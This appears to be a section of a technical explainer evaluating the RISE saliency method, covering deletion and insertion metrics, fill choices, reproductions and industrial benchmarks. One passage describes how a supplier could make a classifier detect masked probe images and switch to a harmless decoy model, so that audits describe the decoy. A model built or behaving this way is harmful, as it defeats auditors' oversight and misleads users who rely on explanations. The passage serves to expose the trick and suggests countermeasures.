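In text, each word or token is a cell. A sentence of 20 words has about a million possible masks, so a few thousand random ones cover it well. A word is either present or absent, so the masks have no soft edges or random shifts. With p = 0.5, the visible-minus-hidden difference is therefore exactly the word's Banzhaf value, and Kernel Banzhaf can estimate it without the complications of a moving grid. The user still has to choose a fill, such as a blank token or a neutral word. Wijayasingha notes that the method behind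 the frame subsets, which its inventors had tested on text, images and genetic data, gave similar predictions with different fills. Brunke and colleagues found large differences between fills for images, so the choice may sometimes matter for text too.

A single saliency value is harder to interpret for a word than for an image region, because words change each other's meaning. Suppose a classifier that rates how positive a review is gives 0.8 to a sentence with "not bad", 0.1 if only "bad" is visible, 0.4 if only "not" is visible and 0.5 if neither is. At p = 0.5, the mean score is 0.6 with "not" visible and 0.3 with it hidden, a difference of 0.3. For "bad", both means are 0.45, so the difference is 0, although hiding "bad" in the full sentence halves the score.

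## Are the maps faithful to the model?

A saliency map is faithful if the regions it marks are the ones that drive the model's score. For most photographs nobody knows which regions those are, so Petsiuk and colleagues tested their maps against the model itself, using two measures called deletion and insertion. Similar tests already existed, but the versions published with RISE became standard. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies the two measures to a vision-language model, removing and restoring tokens instead of pixels, and calls the measures "RISE".

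### Deletion and insertion

The deletion score comes from a simple loop:

1. Record the model's score for the intact image.
2. Set the N most salient remaining pixels to zero and record the score again.
3. Repeat step 2 until every pixel is zero.
4. Plot the scores against the share of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

A low area under the deletion curve is good, because removing the most important pixels should make the score fall sharply early on. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores its pixels N at a time, most salient first, until the image is intact. A high area under the insertion curve is good.

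In the four-cell image from the first section, the RISE map ranks a and b above c and d. Removing the cells in that order gives scores of 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, and an area under the score curve of 0.15. Removing c and d first gives scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and an area of 0.55. Random orders give an average area of 0.32.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose different fills for the deletion and insertion tests. Deletion uses a constant value because a good classifier can reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings and the detail that remains. Insertion starts from a blurred image because a patch pasted onto a plain canvas has a sharp outline, which the classifier may mistake for an object. Starting from a blurred image also gave higher scores for every method they compared.

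The insertion and deletion scores are averages of a probability, so they depend on the classifier's confidence as well as on the map. Brunke and colleagues point out that the scores are not normalised. A photograph whose class starts at a probability of 0.4 will usually get a lower (better) deletion score than one that starts at 0.9, even if its map is worse. This makes comparisons between networks unreliable. In Petsiuk and colleagues' tests, insertion scores were better on ResNet50, but all four methods had better deletion scores on VGG16. They nevertheless write that the values are better for ResNet50 because it is the better classifier.

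### The pointing game

The pointing game counts a hit if the highest point of the map lies inside the box a person drew around the object. The score is the fraction of maps that are hits, averaged over the object categories.

The pointing game measures how well a map agrees with people about where the object is. If a classifier recognises cars by the road, a map that correctly highlights the road would count as a miss, and one that wrongly highlights the car would count as a hit. Petsiuk and colleagues make this point and report the pointing game only for completeness.

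A high score is also easier to get than it seems. Sakowicz found that the boxes in the ImageNet validation photographs cover 47% of the average picture, so a random point would hit almost half the time. In his runs with ResNet50, RISE hit in 88.7% of photographs with one object but only 75.9% of those with five or more. He attributes the drop to the boxes covering less of the picture when there are many small objects.

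### The original results and their reproduction

The table shows the results Petsiuk and colleagues published in 2018 for the ImageNet validation photographs. The last row shows Sakowicz's later run of RISE.

| | Deletion, ResNet50 (lower is better) | Insertion, ResNet50 (higher is better) | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grad-CAM** | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
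| **Sliding window** | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| **LIME** | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| **RISE** | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| **RISE, Sakowicz** | 0.099 | 0.658 | 0.088 | 0.597 |

RISE had the best score in all four columns of the original comparison, but it also used the most model calls. It used 4,000 or 8,000 masks per image, compared with 1,000 samples for LIME and 441 positions for a 64-pixel sliding window moved 8 pixels at a time. The table therefore doesn't show which black-box method would score best with the same number of calls.

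In the pointing game with VGG16, RISE scored 87.3% on PASCAL VOC, against 80.0% for the best competitor. On the harder COCO photographs, it led by only 50.7% to 49.6%. With ResNet50, it came third on both datasets. CAM, which uses a network's last feature maps, beat it by 90.6% to 88.9% on VOC and by 58.4% to 55.6% on COCO. Unlike RISE, all the competitors used the network's internals.

In Sakowicz's run on all 50,000 validation photographs, both the insertion and deletion scores were lower than the published ones, which is worse for insertion but better for deletion. He ruled out his analysis code, the evaluation procedure and the reduced numerical precision, but did not find what caused the difference.

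All four of his scores are 8 to 10% below the published ones, as they would be if the classifier had given the explained class a slightly lower probability throughout. He may have explained the labelled class, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues explained the class that the network ranked first. This would lower the scores because the network sometimes ranks another class above the labelled one. Running the evaluation with both choices would test this guess.

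Sakowicz's reproduction neither confirms nor refutes the original ranking. His insertion score of 0.658 for RISE is below the published scores of Grad-CAM and LIME, but he copied those scores instead of running the two methods himself. Other groups have reported insertion scores of about 0.55 for RISE on networks of the ResNet50 type, so comparing scores from different papers means little.

The published averages are also a poor guide to any single map. Across three runs, the ResNet50 deletion score varied by only 0.0005, because averaging over thousands of photographs hides the noise in each photograph's map. Brunke and colleagues made three maps for each of 1,000 photographs, with 32,768 masks per map, and the three maps agreed within their threshold for only 389 photographs. They chose the threshold from the peak of a histogram and a check by eye, so the exact number isn't important. If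 their maps ran from 0 to 255, the threshold allowed a typical difference of about 3.5% of that range, which is strict.

### Masked images are unlike training images

A classifier trained on whole photographs has had few training images with half the picture missing, so its score for such an image may reflect the missing half more than the visible one. This objection applies to RISE maps and also to the deletion and insertion tests, which feed the classifier similar images.

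Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that a method ranked highest, trained a new model on the altered images so that its training data included such images, and measured how much its performance dropped. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of explanation tests on breast MRI scans, several methods did little better than a random ranking in this benchmark.

Retraining produces a different model from the one the map explains. If a photograph contains two equally good clues and the original model used only one, the new model can learn from the other, so its accuracy may hardly fall even though the map was right. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class, since a map that covers a dog exactly leaves a dog-shaped gap. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that fixed-value fills can confound such results, and that this led to tests like ROAD,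 whose fills stay closer to ordinary images.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) instead scores methods by single deletions, keeping the altered images within the range the model was trained on. It ranks 23 methods and shows that Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, can outperform perturbation methods. It also reports that the sign of the values matters more than researchers had assumed. A plain RISE map has no negative values when the score is a probability, so tests of this kind should use the visible-minus-hidden difference for RISE.

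RISE is partly protected from the damage that masking does to an image because it compares masked images only with other masked images. If the damage lowers every score by the same amount, the difference between the average scores when a pixel is visible and when it is hidden doesn't change. The map goes wrong when the effect of the damage depends on its position, for example because a grey patch looks like an object on a road but not in the sky.

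### Testing RISE with its own kind of mask

RISE builds its maps from the model's outputs on images with some pixels set to zero, and the deletion metric also sets pixels to zero. RISE may therefore have an advantage on this metric whether or not its maps describe the model better.

RISE's masking and the deletion metric overlap less than this suggests. At p = 0.5, RISE almost always hides between a third and two thirds of the image, but good maps gain their advantage early in the deletion curve, when the image is nearly intact. Deletion also leaves hard edges, unlike RISE's soft masks.

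Brunke and colleagues also compared a RISE map and a Grad-CAM map of a flamingo photograph, using a version of deletion that removes one pixel at a time. Grad-CAM scored better with the fill that RISE had used to make its map, while RISE scored better with a blurred fill. This is only one photograph, but it shows that using the same fill to make and score the maps doesn't always favor RISE. A fair test would make RISE maps with one fill and score them with several others.

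### Rankings that change with the test

Whether RISE or Grad-CAM does better can depend on the fill, the measure and the image. For the flamingo, changing only the fill reversed the ranking. With the blurred fill, RISE did better when the most salient pixels were removed first and worse when the least salient were removed first. With the fill held constant, Grad-CAM had the better map for a chimpanzee and RISE had the better map for a lighthouse beacon.

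Larger studies confirm that the fill matters. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) scored several explanation methods with nine different fills and concluded that deletion depends too much on the fill to be reliable. Insertion's ranking was stable with ResNet50 but less so with a vision transformer. *Learn to Rank* (2026) responds by averaging its curves over black, mean-coloured and blurred fills. This prevents anyone from picking the most flattering fill, but it can hide cases where the ranking reverses between fills, so papers should report the separate results as well as the average.

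*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* studied maps of defects on silicon wafers. It paired each of four networks with a method suited to its design and computed deletion with two fills.

| Deletion score (lower is better) | Zero fill | Blurred fill |
|---|---|---|
| **ViT-Tiny, attention rollout** | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| **Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM** | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| **ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM** | 0.486 | 0.559 |
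| **DenseNet121, Grad-CAM** | 0.544 | 0.681 |

Attention rollout, which follows a transformer's attention weights from layer to layer, ranks first by a wide margin when the test replaces pixels with zeros, but third when it blurs them. This is probably because zero means "no chip here" on a wafer map, so zeros remove a defect, while blur only smears a cluster of defective chips. Zero is therefore the better fill for this task. This argument doesn't extend to ordinary photographs, where no pixel value has such a clear meaning.

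Xu, Plumbley and Wang (2026) raise other objections to the measures in *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*. The insertion curves published for three related methods almost coincide, so insertion can't distinguish the methods. They also argue that most pixels in a map have values close to zero and that the order among them is arbitrary, so the later steps of deletion amount to random masking.

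Their version drops insertion and stops removing pixels once the map, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, falls below 0.2. It also divides each fall in accuracy by the share of the input already removed, so a fall at 2% counts ten times as much as one at 20%. The emphasis on early steps is sensible, but the threshold is a problem for RISE because it makes the result depend on the map's values as well as their order. In the earlier dog-and-cat example, the visible means at p = 0.5 were 0.70 for the dog, 0.35 for the irrelevant cell and 0.25 for the cat. After rescaling, the irrelevant cell gets 0.22, which is above the threshold, so it is removed too.

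The evidence also doesn't justify dropping the insertion metric. Three similar methods may well get similar insertion curves, and in the ImageNet comparisons described earlier, insertion separated RISE from Sobol attribution much more clearly than deletion did.

### What one number per region leaves out

A RISE map shows each region's average effect but not how regions act together. Deletion curves can recover some of this information. The first section described two classifiers with the same map. The second classifier scores 1.0 when a and b are both visible, 0 when only one is, and 0.2 when neither is.

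When the cells are removed in the order of the map, the second classifier's scores are 1.0, 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The score couldn't rise from 0 to 0.2 if every visible cell only added to it. This rise is visible in the plot but not in the area of 0.25, so the curves are worth looking at even when the table reports only their areas.

A deletion curve tests only one sequence of images, so it can reveal that regions interact but not which of the many possible combinations matter. Computing the effects of pairs of regions from the stored scores, as HSIC attribution does, would show which pairs matter.

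### Tests with a known answer

Some tests get around the lack of a known correct answer by using images or models for which part of the answer is certain. The markers planted in the training photographs for D-RISE are one example. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) applies a similar idea to classifiers. Its simplest test joins four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid, and a good map for one class should concentrate on that class's photograph.

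A stricter test, DiFull, disconnects the other photographs from the output, so they can't affect the score. The grid contains two photographs of the same class, in opposite corners. A method that merely highlights things that look like the class will mark both, although the model uses only one.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports poor results for RISE on the plain grid in every setting and at every network layer. Occlusion did well on DiFull, because hiding a photograph that is disconnected from the output being explained doesn't change that output.

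Yet RISE was among the best methods in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which also uses a grid of photographs. Changes to an image that are too small for people to see can alter many saliency maps, so this test counts only what provably survives any change up to a set size. RISE placed its top 10% of pixels almost perfectly, and its results varied least as the permitted change grew.

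The offset in RISE maps probably explains much of the contradiction, and it may also have distorted the comparison with Score-CAM. If the visible mean is 0.5 in the correct photograph and 0.3 in the other three, only 36% of the map's total value is in the correct photograph, but all of the top 10% of pixels are. On DiFull, the exact visible-minus-hidden difference is zero for every cell that covers only disconnected photographs. A low score for a plain RISE map may therefore come from a fault in how the test scores the map.

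### Models that respond to masking

Someone could build a model that misleads RISE by behaving differently when part of the image is missing. Suppose a supplier's classifier relies on a feature it shouldn't use. The supplier could add a check that sends any image containing patches of uniform grey to a second, harmless classifier. Practically every image that RISE submits contains such patches, so the map would describe the harmless classifier, while the original classifier would still handle real photographs.

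The deletion and insertion metrics wouldn't expose this. Every image in a deletion curve except the first has missing pixels, so the harmless classifier produces nearly the whole curve and the map gets a good score. Brunke and colleagues, who worked at Volkswagen, say perturbation methods can be used to validate black-box models from suppliers, who may benefit from a clean result.

A user can make the trick harder. Covering a tiny, unimportant corner of an image should hardly change the score of a model without the switch, but the score will jump if the switch reacts to any grey patch. Filling the masked areas with patches from other photographs also makes the masking harder to detect than a uniform fill does. A careful supplier could design around both measures, though, and no finite set of queries rules out special behaviour on untested images. If the stakes are high, the user needs access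 to the model's internals or a test on real photographs with and without the suspect feature.

### Recent comparisons

The industrial audit of 2026 is one of the most detailed recent comparisons of RISE with other methods. It ran RISE on every network with 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid and p = 0.5. The wafer maps are 64 by 64 pixel images in nine classes, and the results cover 198 images. "Own method" means Grad-CAM for the first three networks and attention rollout for ViT-Tiny.

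| Wafer maps | Deletion, own method (lower is better) | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, own method (higher is better) | Insertion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Swin-Tiny** | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.480 | 0.823 |
| **DenseNet121** | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.501 | 0.823 |
| **ResNet18 with attention modules** | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.531 | 0.858 |
| **ViT-Tiny** | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.689 | 0.818 |

RISE wins every comparison by a wide margin. Some of these wins are over a weak competitor, since Grad-CAM did no better than removing pixels in random order, which gave 0.498 for ResNet18 and 0.508 for DenseNet121. Attention rollout did much better than chance, but RISE's deletion score was less than half of rollout's. The audit repeated the test with the blurred fill only for the networks' own methods, so it's unknown whether RISE would keep its lead with that fill.

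The results reverse on MVTec AD, which contains photographs of manufactured objects in 15 categories, such as carpets and transistors. The networks had to label each object as good or defective. The audit used 200 photographs of defective objects. The last two columns show how much the map overlaps the true outline of the defect.

| MVTec AD | Deletion, own method | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, own method | Insertion, RISE | Overlap, own method | Overlap, RISE |
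|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet18 with attention modules** | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.846 | 0.905 | 0.133 | 0.165 |
| **DenseNet121** | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.937 | 0.141 | 0.206 |
| **Swin-Tiny** | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.909 | 0.927 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| **ViT-Tiny** | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.855 | 0.792 | 0.244 | 0.116 |

For three networks, Grad-CAM beats RISE on deletion, but RISE overlaps more with the real defects. For ViT-Tiny, RISE does better on deletion and Grad-CAM overlaps more with the defects. A map can evidently locate the defect better and still be worse at showing what the network responds to. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the wafers, because each network was trained only once for this test.

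The audit suggests that these networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, may represent images too differently for RISE to probe them equally well. The insertion scores point to a simpler explanation. They are high for every method, so the networks give "defective" a high probability even when most of the picture is still blank. If a missing patch looks like a defect, nearly every random mask gets a high score, and RISE has little variation to work with, as in the photograph of several goldfish. The 4,000 recorded scores for each image would show whether this happened. It might be better to fill the masked areas with the same part of a photograph of a flawless object.

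Finer grids didn't help. With 16 cells a side, RISE's deletion score for ViT-Tiny worsened from 0.656 to 0.989. The audit concludes that coarse cells weren't the cause, but the finer grids left fewer masks per cell, about 16 with 16 cells a side and 4 with 32. This made their maps noisier, and the test doesn't separate the effect of noise from that of cell size.

RISE's other disadvantage is that it needs 4,000 model calls per image here, while attention rollout needs one. The audit recommends RISE for checking other methods offline and the faster methods for explanations that an operator needs immediately.

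Newer benchmarks on vision transformers often include RISE in its original form. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares methods on transformers and convolutional networks, divides by the expected mask value, as in the published formula, and this adds avoidable noise to its RISE maps. On transformers, a variant that uses the network's architecture may also be a stronger competitor than the original. In *Learn to Rank*, Transformer Input Sampling, which leaves tokens out instead of covering pixels, scored 0.197 on deletion and 0.627 on insertion on ImageNet. Two attention-based methods scored 0.218 and 0.234 on deletion, and 0.587 and 0.574 on insertion. Transformer Input Sampling took 0.42 seconds per image, while the other two took 0.16 each.
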